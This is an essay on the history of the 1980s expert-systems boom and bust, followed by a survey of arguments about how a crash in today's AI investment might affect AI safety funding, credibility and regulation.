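# What the Expert Systems Collapse Teaches about Investment Cycles and Attention to AI Safety

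## How expert systems rose and collapsed

Expert systems are computer programs that answer questions in one narrow field by applying if-then rules collected from human specialists. Companies and governments spent heavily on them in the 1980s. At the end of the decade the market collapsed, and funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research shrank with it. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, now disagree about whether a fall in AI investment would weaken, strengthen or barely affect safety research and regulation. The expert systems collapse is the closest thing to direct evidence, because no other commercial boom in AI has collapsed yet.

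### How an expert system works

The two main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts of one subject, and an inference engine, which applies them to a particular case. Because the engine contains nothing about the subject, a firm can reuse it in another field by replacing the rules. Much of the 1980s industry relied on the hope that engines could be reused this way.

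Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its rules sit in the computer as expressions in Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research, but they translate easily into English, as Shortliffe showed in *Details of the Consultation System*. Slightly shortened, three of them run as follows:

- RULE036: If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and is anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (.6) that it is bacteroides.
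- RULE060: If the organism is bacteroides, then choose a drug from clindamycin (.99), chloramphenicol (.99), erythromycin (.57), tetracycline (.28) and carbenicillin (.27).
- RULE145: If the drug under consideration is clindamycin, erythromycin or one of three others, and the patient has meningitis, then it is definite (1) that the drug is not a candidate.

Suppose a patient has meningitis, and the laboratory has grown an organism from a culture but not yet identified it. MYCIN starts from its goal, choosing a drug, and works backward to the facts it needs, a method called backward chaining. RULE060 can recommend drugs, but only for a particular organism, so MYCIN next tries to identify the organism. For each fact it may need, the program has a list of the rules that can establish it, and the list for identity includes RULE036. That rule depends on three laboratory results, which the program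 asks the doctor to enter. From these results, RULE036 concludes that the organism is bacteroides, with a certainty of .6. RULE060 then lists five drugs, and RULE145 removes clindamycin and erythromycin because the patient has meningitis, which leaves chloramphenicol at the top of the list.

A real consultation was messier because several rules could bear on the same fact with different strengths. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

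R1, later renamed XCON, ran its rules in the other direction, starting from the data and applying whichever rule fit at each step. This is called forward chaining. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose VAX computers each consisted of about 90 components. His paper *R1: The Formative Years* describes how the program takes a customer's order, adds or swaps parts until the order is complete and consistent, and draws diagrams of how everything fits together. DEC had tried to do this job with a conventional program and failed. Its factories used R1 regularly from January 1980.

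The work of getting rules out of specialists became known as knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project's own history, credits the term to Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor whose laboratory produced MYCIN. A knowledge engineer interviews an expert, writes candidate rules and runs them on test cases. When the program gets a case wrong, the engineer traces the chain of rules back to the faulty one and takes it to the expert. This went well on MYCIN. Shortliffe could quickly show the project's two physicians what followed from the rules they had just stated, and they found chains of rules easy to follow and criticise. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

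### The boom

MYCIN recommended antibiotics about as accurately as physicians did, and PROSPECTOR, a program for judging mineral deposits, came close to geological consultants, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis on AI companies. But XCON, which configured orders for DEC's VAX computers, was the system businesses noticed, because it saved money. Its first release held 480 rules, according to Thomas Haigh's 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Haigh writes that almost every textbook or magazine piece on expert systems said XCON had cut months from the delivery of a VAX. DEC boasted that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year, though that is the company's own figure for a system it was promoting. The lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives $25 million for XCON, along with 80,000 orders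 processed by 1986 at 95–98% accuracy.

Firms entered the market quickly. Feigenbaum's group had already removed the medical rules from MYCIN to make EMYCIN, a reusable engine that a buyer could load with rules for another field. Such products were called shells. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies and John McDermott co-founded another, and one entrepreneur of the period remembered about one new company appearing each week. Four shell makers, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Carnegie Group and Inference, got so much publicity that they were nicknamed the "Gang of Four". By Phillips's figures, they had raised a total of $72 million by 1986, much of it from large companies that were also customers. General Motors and Procter & Gamble held stakes in Teknowledge; Ford and Lockheed in Inference; and DEC, Texas Instruments and Boeing in Carnegie Group.

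Lisp programs were large, and ordinary computers of the 1970s ran them badly, so Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight at MIT's AI laboratory designed a computer for Lisp and had a prototype by 1974. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of this work in 1980. Lisp Machines Inc. sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox later entered the business. By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million a year, and Symbolics held 58% of it.

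Governments also funded AI. In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, in which the state, industry and universities set out together to make AI practical by 1992. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book about the project that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles. Feigenbaum, a co-founder of Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two firms that stood to gain from a public programme, called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Phillips notes that the fears turned out to be unfounded, but they led Britain to set up its Alvey programme, Europe to start its ESPRIT initiative, and American companies to pool research in a consortium with government backing.

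The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 1983. DARPA had pulled back from AI in the late 1970s because the research had produced little of clear military use. It now promised Congress that the new programme would have direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. The plan assumed that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware. That assumption was wrong, and it led to much of what followed.

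The size of the industry is hard to determine. Phillips found that reputable magazines gave very different numbers for the same year, and offers averages only as a rough guide. Sales of expert systems were about $74 million in 1985. In 1986, forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was around $400 million, a fifth of the lowest forecast. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the 1980s with the present boom in language models, cites estimates of about $1 billion for investment in 1985 alone. That figure presumably includes large companies' spending on their own AI groups, and if so, investment in the technology far exceeded sales.

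### The warning of 1984

Some people in the field saw trouble coming while the money was still arriving. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a six-person panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott of XCON) opened with a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapses within five years because the autonomous vehicles fail to roll. In this scenario, the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He added, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen".

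Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought a collapse was coming. Schlumberger, Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Exxon and others had all started AI groups, but there were nowhere near enough trained people to staff them, and many of the recruits had read only one book. He predicted that the groups would disappoint, and that company presidents would then complain about the wasted millions to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the programme managers who understood the research. He also repeated a remark from someone at DARPA that the agency had more money for AI research than there were researchers to spend it on.

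Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, disagreed about public funding, which he thought would hold steady or grow. He expected many failures and a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert systems in the near future, but he thought the successes would keep interest alive. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", milder than a winter, in which the commercial part of the field would spin off and leave researchers in peace.

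John McDermott doubted that disappointed buyers would walk away. He considered four mistaken expectations a customer might have, about what tasks the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how well the finished system would perform. In each case, he thought the customer would learn from the mistake and carry on. When someone in the audience complained that XCON seemed to be the only success, he named several others but admitted that he didn't know how much they were used.

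Haigh concludes that Drew McDermott's scenario came true by the end of the decade, much as he had described it. Ohlander was right about the shakeout but wrong about the funding. The most instructive error is in John McDermott's list, which leaves out the cost of keeping a working system up to date. DEC's experience with his own program became the standard example of that cost.

### Why the market collapsed

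The trouble began with the cost of writing rules. Specialists often could not put what they knew into a form that a programmer could encode, and Senator identifies acquiring and representing this knowledge as the major cost of developing any expert system. A shell contained everything except the knowledge, so its makers left the customer to produce the expensive part, usually with a computer department that had never done anything like it. Senator writes that the market wanted complete products for particular industries with the knowledge already inside.

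Shell makers ended up doing the work for their customers as consultants. This pleased customers but ruined the business, because an extra copy of a software product costs almost nothing, while a consulting firm can grow only by hiring. The venture capitalists behind these companies had meant to invest in software firms. Custom work brought in 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986, and the company had still not made a profit by 1989.

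Lisp made things worse because the data an expert system needed sat in corporate databases and in programs written in other languages. Customers had to build connections to them, and the few programmers who knew Lisp were expensive. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems of the 1980s went into use. That may be too harsh, since a conference that AAAI founded in 1989 for applications already in service drew 30 papers in its first year, though only six had the word "expert" in their titles. Phillips's comparison between firms also suggests that Lisp was a handicap, since Neuron Data, which wrote its shell in standard languages from the start, did better than Teknowledge and Gold Hill, which switched late.

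Even the systems that reached daily use kept costing money. Their rules were brittle, meaning that answers became unreliable at or beyond the edge of the system's subject, and the programs lacked the common sense to notice. The systems also could not learn, so someone had to rewrite rules by hand for every new product, price or drug. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts then had to hire scarce specialists to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up. Sometimes the gain was small even when the program worked. Senator points out that diagnosis is a minor part of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnoses well saves the doctor little time.

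Doug Lenat's Cyc, a research project that began in the consortium, tried to fix the brittleness directly. It aimed to write down everyday knowledge until the program knew enough to read books and teach itself the rest. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. The project is still going, with some 30 million rules, but the program never became able to teach itself.

Makers of specialized hardware had a separate problem. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun sold in far larger numbers and improved faster than any small firm's special processor could. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. According to Phillips, it was still much more productive than a Sun with similar specifications, but it cost about twice as much, and fewer and fewer buyers paid the difference. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987.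 This part of the collapse would probably have happened even if expert systems had thrived, because the software would have moved to the cheaper machines.

Then the government pulled back. DARPA's purchases and research contracts made up a large share of the AI market, and companies that came out of university laboratories had grown used to them. Speech recognition did well under DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, but other projects disappointed, and budgets were tightening anyway. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up the autonomous land vehicle. Its leaders then moved the computing money to high-performance numerical machines, and so, in the words of the programme's historians, "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". Firms that might have survived on corporate customers alone struggled to make the switch. The press, which had helped to promote the industry, became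 critical of it at about the same time.

Phillips's account draws on more than twenty interviews and many press reports, but it has limits. Phillips chose the industry precisely because so many of its companies failed, and every cause the thesis lists (academic founders, muddled business models, too much hype) was also present in plenty of firms that prospered. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time, reached the market through the same kind of startup and also rested on bold ideas that many people doubted. Oracle and its rivals did very well, so hype and professors in charge can't be the whole explanation. Haigh attributes the difference to skills, because most companies never built the in-house expertise that expert systems demanded. This fits well with Senator's more technical list, because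 the systems' brittleness and inability to learn made those skills so expensive to keep.

Expert systems died out as a separate product, sold at a price that assumed they could stand in for an expert, but their rule-based approach survived. Oracle and other database vendors built rule processing into their products, and in the 1990s the industry sold much the same idea as "business logic." Phillips's title comes from a common remark among participants that once a program worked, nobody called it AI any more.

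### Four kinds of decline

People use "AI winter" loosely, for anything from a bad month on the stock market to a generation of neglect. Separating four things makes it easier to learn from the 1980s.

A correction is a sharp fall in the market price of AI companies, whatever happens to their spending or their technology. Carnegie Group is a small example from the following decade. It sold shares to the public at $8 in 1995, and they later fell as low as $1.75. The company had still grown to 300 people by the time a British firm bought it in 1998.

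An investment bust is a fall in spending on AI research, staff and computing, as happened when DARPA redirected its computing budget and corporate AI groups lost their backing. An AI winter is a longer period, lasting years, in which both funding and interest stay low. Students, journalists and investors turn to other fields, and researchers seeking grants avoid calling their work AI. The late 1980s brought a bust, and a winter followed.

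Finally, a capability slowdown is slower improvement in what AI systems can do. But Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *Between the Booms* (2024), shows that methods kept improving through the winter. In 1984 IBM had a program that could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could produce a usable transcript of continuous speech. Bell Labs trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, to read handwritten digits. In 1996 its technology went into commercial machines for reading cheques. Much of this work had other names, such as pattern recognition and machine learning, and IBM did not regard its speech work as AI.

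These were not the methods the boom had funded. Expert systems did stall, and someone who judged AI by its rule-based programs in 1986 would have seen ten poor years ahead. But that was a slowdown in one line of work. Loss of faith in the dominant approach seems to have made room for others, and Haigh likewise says the field became more varied once it was out of fashion.

### How many winters there were

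Most short histories of AI count two winters. They date the first from about 1974 to 1980 and usually blame it on the Lighthill Report of 1973, in which the mathematician James Lighthill, writing for Britain's Science Research Council, attacked ambitious AI work. Senator uses the same dates. Phillips in effect does too, writing that British AI lost its funding because of the report and took ten years to recover.

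Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the 1970s winter never happened. His best evidence is that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. By then one in eleven of the association's members belonged to the group. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose steadily through the decade. American military money did become harder to get, which Haigh attributes to a 1973 law, a product of the Vietnam years, that limited the Pentagon's research agency to funding work with a direct military use. The change hurt a handful of elite laboratories that had been receiving large contracts through informal agreements. Their members later wrote the memoirs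 and gave the keynote speeches, and Haigh thinks the rest of the field came to accept their experience as its own history.

Membership lists measure interest, though, and a winter in the sense used above also requires low funding. Haigh's figures do not show how much money the wider community had, and he acknowledges that they are a first step. Britain may well have had a real bust in the 1970s. The case against a winter looks strong for the United States, since the field's membership nearly tripled in five years.

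The same measure also weakens the case for the later winter, as Haigh partly concedes. He suspects that counts of students, researchers and publications would show steady progress towards a settled profession in both decades. University courses in AI did not disappear after 1987, and in South Korea funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. But for Britain and the United States, the evidence of a real winter after the expert systems boom is much stronger. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the height of the boom.

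There is less agreement about when the winter ended. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, while Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), extends it into the early 2000s. The end date affects any estimate of how long safety researchers might have to wait if it happened again. Haigh's start date matters more, because if the 1970s don't count, there has been only one AI winter, which certainly occurred in two countries, and every lesson drawn from it rests on a single case.

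## Three views of what a crash would do to AI safety

A single historical case leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Since 2024, some people have argued that a crash would weaken AI safety work, others that it would strengthen it, and others that it would barely matter. They mostly reason from more recent crashes in cryptocurrency, housing and internet shares, and from what they know of donors and politicians.

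Much of the debate took place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is for followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. LessWrong is an older forum where many ideas about AI risk first circulated. The question has since become less hypothetical. In late October 2026, Mathis (2026) reported in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* that Wall Street still expected AI to transform the economy, but that investors were pulling back funding.

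### A crash would weaken safety work

In May 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set out this case in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (Todd, 2024). He began with Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, whose shares had lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. To estimate the chance of another such fall, Todd looked at options, contracts that let the holder buy or sell a share later at a price agreed now. Options cost more when traders expect bigger swings in the share price, so their prices can be used to calculate the expected swing, called implied volatility. Nvidia's was about 60% a year, from which Todd derived a chance of about 15% that the shares would fall by more than half within a year.

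Traders commonly assume that changes in the logarithm of a share price follow a bell curve. A fall by half changes the logarithm by −0.69. At a volatility of 60%, one standard deviation over a year is 0.60, so a halving is about 1.16 standard deviations down, and the chance of a fall at least that large is about 12%. The usual option formula also shifts the centre of the curve down by half the variance (0.18) and up by the interest rate (about 0.05), which raises the chance to roughly 17%. Todd's figure is between the two.

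A commenter under the post got only 5% by using delta, the amount an option's price moves when the share price moves by a dollar. Traders often treat delta as a rough probability that the option will pay out, but this works badly for a share as volatile as Nvidia. In the same formula, an option that pays out if Nvidia halves has a 17% chance of doing so but a delta of only about 6%, so the two estimates are closer than they look. A better reason to lower Todd's estimate is that buyers of these options pay extra for protection against a crash, which makes the implied chance higher than the chance traders expect.

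Todd thought a crash could happen even if the technology did not disappoint. Spending on AI chips in 2024 made sense only if revenue from AI software reached hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years and came close to a trillion by 2030. Investors might sell if revenue failed to double in some year, and a recession or a rise in interest rates could also lead them to sell. Todd thought the market was underpricing AI in the long run, and kept about half of his share holdings in AI companies.

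A crash would first harm safety work by reducing its funding. Many of its donors hold AI shares, some of them deliberately, so that they will have the most money if AI advances quickly, a practice called mission hedging. Other shares and cryptocurrency would probably fall at the same time, so donors' capital might halve. Todd expected funding to tighten noticeably, though less than in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism.

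People who had warned loudly about AI would also look like alarmists who fell for a bubble, and for some years new policy would be harder to pass because the urgency would have gone. Todd was predicting how other people would react, and he did not consider the reaction reasonable. He wrote that a halving of AI share prices might push back his own estimate of when transformative AI arrives by a couple of years, but would hardly change how much effort he thought safety deserved. He also described a spiral in which funders cut projects, morale drops, people in the field quarrel, and press coverage of the quarrels lowers morale further. His main practical suggestions were that safety organisations should plan for a funding squeeze, and that advocates should be careful about hyping what AI will do in the short term, because it makes the case for safety seem to depend on those predictions.

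Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, takes the point about reputation further in *Bubble Politics*, an essay published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He thinks AI progress would survive a crash almost intact, but policy work would not.

According to this argument, investors can't bet on AI in general. They buy chips, data centres and shares in particular companies, and each of these pays off only in some futures. Some have bet that a few countries will host computing for the whole world, others that every country will want its own. Some have backed companies that train models, while others have backed companies that build products on those models and would lose their market if the models did everything themselves. These bets can't all succeed, so as it becomes clearer which future is coming, holders of the losing ones will sell, even if AI is doing very well. The selling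 then worries politicians, whose goodwill the industry needs for permits, energy and government contracts, and as their support weakens, the remaining investors become more nervous.

Leicht also argues that most specialists in advanced AI gained influence in government by being right that AI would move faster than officials expected. To keep that influence, they emphasized the most dramatic interpretations of test results and investment figures. If the bubble burst, it would look like proof that they had been wrong, however the technology was progressing, and officials keep notes of past meetings. Leicht expects proposals aimed at catastrophic risks to be hit especially hard. These proposals depend on people believing in very rapid progress, and they lack a natural base of political support because the right dislikes regulation and the left doubts that AI is so powerful.

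The government's support for the industry would also lose credibility, and politicians in both American parties who are hostile to technology companies could dismiss experts' warnings along with their enthusiasm. Leicht advises policy advocates to go quiet for a while after a crash, because repeatedly explaining that they had never ruled out a bubble, even if accurate, would remind everyone of the old predictions.

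Leicht also allows for better outcomes. Investors might move their money from one part of AI to another. A small burst could even help by separating AI policy from reactions to the latest product. This separation would be useful because some of the most serious risks come from systems that companies use internally and never sell.

A LessWrong post, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, adds that safety advocates would lose credibility because of the companies' marketing as well as their own forecasts. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) It accuses OpenAI in particular of using the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to excite investors. If the investment fails, the public would see warnings about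 AGI as part of the sales pitch.

A crash could also reduce the safety work that companies do themselves. In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expects that after a burst the big cloud companies would stop building data centres, lay off staff and pause spending on anything that does not earn money, including research. He is referring to AI research for public purposes, such as medicine and weather forecasting, which companies now pay for and could quickly drop. But safety teams are in a similar position, because they cost a great deal and bring in little direct revenue.

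Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, expects a loss of credibility but thinks effective altruism's funding will not dry up, even after a financial crash orders of magnitude larger than FTX, which the essay predicts. Todd and Leicht want to protect the experts' standing, whereas Bouchard would like the experts to reconsider their views and hopes the burst will lead to soul-searching in a movement that has staked so much on AI arriving soon.

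### A crash would be the best chance for binding rules

Some campaigners are waiting for the same anger at technology companies that worries Leicht. In August 2024 an EA Forum thread, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, asked readers what they would do in a crash. One answered that effective altruists should use the lull in lobbying and the public discontent to lock in the rules they already wanted: controls on large models, enforcement before harm occurs, and international treaties. Remmelt, a campaigner who posts under his first name, proposed rules similar to those for approving medicines. A company would have to design a model for uses it had specified in advance, and independent auditors would check the company's safety tests before it could sell the model.

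In the same thread, on 20 August 2024, Remmelt put the chance of a crash within five years at 80% or more. He defined a crash as a large reduction in AI investment together with a crash in the shares of AI companies, both lasting at least three months. He was therefore predicting both a correction and an investment bust, though three months is far too short to count as an AI winter. He revised the number often, cutting it to 40% after the 2024 American election because he had underestimated how quickly technology executives would gain influence over the new administration, and later raising it to 70%. The cut implies that he thinks political influence can sustain investment in AI.

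Remmelt (2025) makes the fullest statement of the case in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, posted on LessWrong in April 2025. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and facing competition from cheap models. If investors stopped covering the losses, he argued, executives would be short of cash, distracted and less able to fight off restrictions. Journalists who had praised the companies would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the wasted money. During that window, artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, workers and others with complaints about AI could agree on rules that the companies would normally block.

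Supporters of the idea have listed limits on computing power, restrictions on collecting data from the web, product liability, worker protections, and enforcement of existing laws. They concede that rules aimed at AGI itself are a large exception, and would become harder to pass because the public would no longer believe that anyone could build it.

Remmelt agreed with Todd and Leicht that talk of powerful AI would persuade few people after a crash, and took this as a reason for safety advocates to change their strategy. Many had taken positions inside companies and governments, an approach he thought was already failing. OpenAI had closed the team it set up to control very advanced AI, and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also thought the safety community was too insular to build alliances among groups that often oppose one another, and too untrained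 or unwilling for civil disobedience. He therefore wanted to fund a movement outside it.

Other campaigners put their hopes in a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments into action. Remmelt thinks a crash would be a better time to campaign, because the companies would be weak. He argues that nobody can know when a warning shot will come, and a convincing one would mean AI was already powerful enough to do great damage. Even then, the industry might win support for building supposedly safer versions. He points to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which continued even though people suspect such work caused a catastrophe.

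LessWrong readers raised several objections to the post. Seth Herd complained that it called for preparation without saying what to prepare, and Remmelt replied that he would publish the organisers' plan later. Vladimir Nesov questioned whether a crash would weaken the model makers. He wrote that companies can quickly cut spending on training and research, but the data centres that serve customers cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves. A slump would therefore mainly hurt the cloud companies, and the excess capacity would make computing cheap for everyone else. Remmelt called this a solid point he had forgotten to consider, and agreed that cheap computing could help OpenAI and Anthropic wait out a bad period. Knight Lee expected that richer firms would buy the ones that failed, people would keep using AI, and only the investors would be outraged.

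Remmelt also put money on his view. In May 2025 Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, would pay $25,000 if there was one. At those odds Remmelt needed a chance of more than one in six to come out ahead on average. He put it at one in four and soon lowered it to one in eight, while Abramovitch put it at about 4%. Two of three things had to happen:

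- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue in any quarter up to the end of 2026 is below $8.5 billion.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost his bet. Ramzanali gives 2025 revenue of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, and by early 2026 each had annualised revenue of about $19 billion. But the bet was a poor test of his argument, as he said when he made it. He thought investors were more likely to pull out than customers, and he had wanted criteria based on investment. He and Abramovitch compromised on revenue because Abramovitch wanted to exclude events that interest rates or tariffs could trigger. Remmelt had planned to give any winnings to an organiser who would rally communities against the weakened companies.

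Critics of the technology industry, most of them outside the AI safety community, make a similar argument for different reasons. Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, is the transcript of a discussion that the website Tech Policy Press published in November 2025. The guests were Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies; Brian Merchant, a journalist in residence there; and Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford. The host, Justin Hendrix, asked whether a crash would create an opening for new protections and regulations.

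West thought that governments had given the industry special treatment because they accepted its story of AGI and a race with China, so the failure of that story could matter a great deal. But she told Hendrix that reformers were not well placed to make the moves that would change things, and that the political climate might not be favorable. She thought they could lay the groundwork, and agreed that they should already be drawing up plans for a burst. She wanted strong antitrust enforcement against the cloud companies, which both own the computing power and have a stake in AI that needs enormous amounts of it, and an industrial policy that would pay for basic research.

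Merchant expected public anger to drive much of the response to a crash. In more than fifteen years of covering technology, he had never seen people so angry at the industry's leaders, who had been announcing that their products would replace half of all jobs. If those leaders also appeared to have caused a recession, he thought the reaction could be fiercer than the one against the banks in 2008, and he suggested that labour groups prepare to push back while the firms were vulnerable. Cummings was less hopeful, predicting that the Trump administration would try to raise share prices before looking after people's basic needs.

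By June 2026, West was urging Congress to act before a crisis. In her testimony to the Senate banking committee, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West, 2026), she also asked lawmakers to stop a bailout that she said had arguably begun, citing a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor that would power Microsoft's data centres and the use of federal land for new data centres. She argued that AI would harm the public even without a crash, by raising electricity prices and by eliminating and devaluing jobs. On that view, waiting for a crash before pursuing reform gives the companies several more years without reform.

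Ramzanali has the most developed plan. He wants Congress to debate reforms now because he thinks, based on the financial legislation that followed 2008, that lawmakers in a crisis have no time for large ideas. In an interview with Hendrix, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix 2026), he said he began the project unsure whether there was a bubble, but the research convinced him that the industry's finances were in bad shape. If deals in which chip and cloud companies invest in their own customers helped cause the crash, he would ban them. He would also have the government buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and turn them into a public computing service. His other proposals are to separate the ownership of data centres from the development of AI models, create a new digital regulator, and ban business models that depend on surveillance.

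The idea has drawn interest from both parties. According to Vanderbilt Law School, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, both spoke at an event where Ramzanali discussed his paper. But Blackburn called for a single federal rulebook that would give companies certainty, a milder measure than breaking them up.

None of Ramzanali's eight groups of proposals deals with the danger that an AI system might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Some reformers regard that danger as a distraction. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, titled his essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. The institute's report, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, is about refusing public money to failing firms. A new regulator could later take on safety rules, but a coalition formed over bailouts, jobs and monopoly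 would have little reason of its own to write them.

### A fall in prices is poor evidence about the technology

In October 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum asked how much the bursting of an AI bubble should change people's minds about AGI arriving soon. The contributor thought it should change them a lot, and argued that investors had paid for large productivity gains that had not arrived, most likely because language models had basic weaknesses that more computing power would not fix. In the contributor's view, a crash would confirm that explanation.

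The most useful reply treated money as both an input to AI research and an indicator of its prospects. As an input, money matters because a crash that cut it off could delay AGI, even if AGI had been close. As an indicator, high prices reflect investors' high expectations, and falling prices may mean they have learned something discouraging. The respondent took the first role seriously but was sceptical about the second, because a bubble could burst for reasons that reveal little about what AI can do, such as export controls on rare earths, trouble at Taiwanese chip factories, one struggling company leaving the market, or one overhyped product disappointing. The respondent also argued that, to be consistent, anyone who would push back their forecast after a crash should have brought it forward during the boom.

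Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years, and that a crash in that period has a 30% chance if the AI arrives and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A crash should then lower their estimate from 50% to 37.5% (0.3 divided by 0.3 + 0.5), and ten years without one should raise it to about 58%. These changes matter, but they are hardly a reason to abandon a field of research. A crash would settle the question only if it were very unlikely in a world where AGI was near.

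The LessWrong post on alignment and bubbles assumes that a bubble would show that language models are not a quick path to AGI, because if they were, there would certainly be no bubble. But it also says that AI could transform the economy and still be a bubble, because the companies might not find a way to keep the value they create. That seems to apply to AGI too, if several companies reached it at about the same time and competition drove down the price.

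Two events of 2026 fit the view that AI share prices can fall without a setback in the technology. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, reports that China's index of AI and technology companies fell by 40% while Chinese models were taking a growing share of the world market. Baker guesses that investors had begun to doubt the companies' future profits. The second event involved a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted very rapid progress. According to The Decoder, the fund reported a gain of 439% for the first half of the year. Days later AI shares dropped, and because the fund had borrowed heavily, its banks demanded more cash and forced it to sell. The forced sale was unrelated to what AI models could do, so an investor could have been right about the technology and still lost heavily.

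People who hold this view conclude that the risks and the need for safety work remain after a crash. Todd and Leicht agree with that conclusion. Both expect AI to keep advancing and think a fall in prices should make little difference to how seriously people take its dangers, but they don't trust donors, officials and journalists to react that way. So the claim that a crash *should* matter little is compatible with either of the other two views.

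Some people make the stronger claim that a crash would change little in practice. In the exchange with Remmelt, Knight Lee did not expect a collapse dramatic enough to change how people and policymakers saw AI or AI companies, partly because the companies would probably not all fail together. He put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Another reader, Mitchell Porter, noted that Google has enormous sums of its own, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rich backers in Microsoft and Amazon. On this view, the technology might change owners, but its users and critics would carry on much as before, and safety advocates should keep lobbying governments and working with companies.

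### Where the views part

The disagreement rests on four questions that evidence could help to answer: whether less money slows AI, whether safety funding falls with AI share prices, where people go after a crash, and whether rules follow booms or busts.

Todd expects a crash to delay AI modestly, mainly because young companies with no revenue would struggle to raise money. Leicht expects a shorter delay, since companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. Nesov's glut of cheap chips might even help some researchers. One LessWrong reader, however, described a loop that could delay AI longer, in which disappointing models make investors hold back, companies cut costs, and the next models disappoint as well. The length of the delay determines how much a loss of safety staff or funding would hurt. If a crash delays AI by several years, a smaller safety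 field might still get its work done, but if AI keeps to its old schedule, the field would shrink when it was most needed.

Todd's forecast of a funding squeeze depends on what the donors own and how they set their budgets. Someone who gives away a fixed share of a fortune each year will give half as much when the fortune halves, but a foundation that spends only a small part of its wealth could keep its grants steady. Bouchard's confidence that funding will not dry up depends on donors doing something like the latter. Neither discusses other sources of safety research, such as the companies' own teams and government institutes, which might fare differently.

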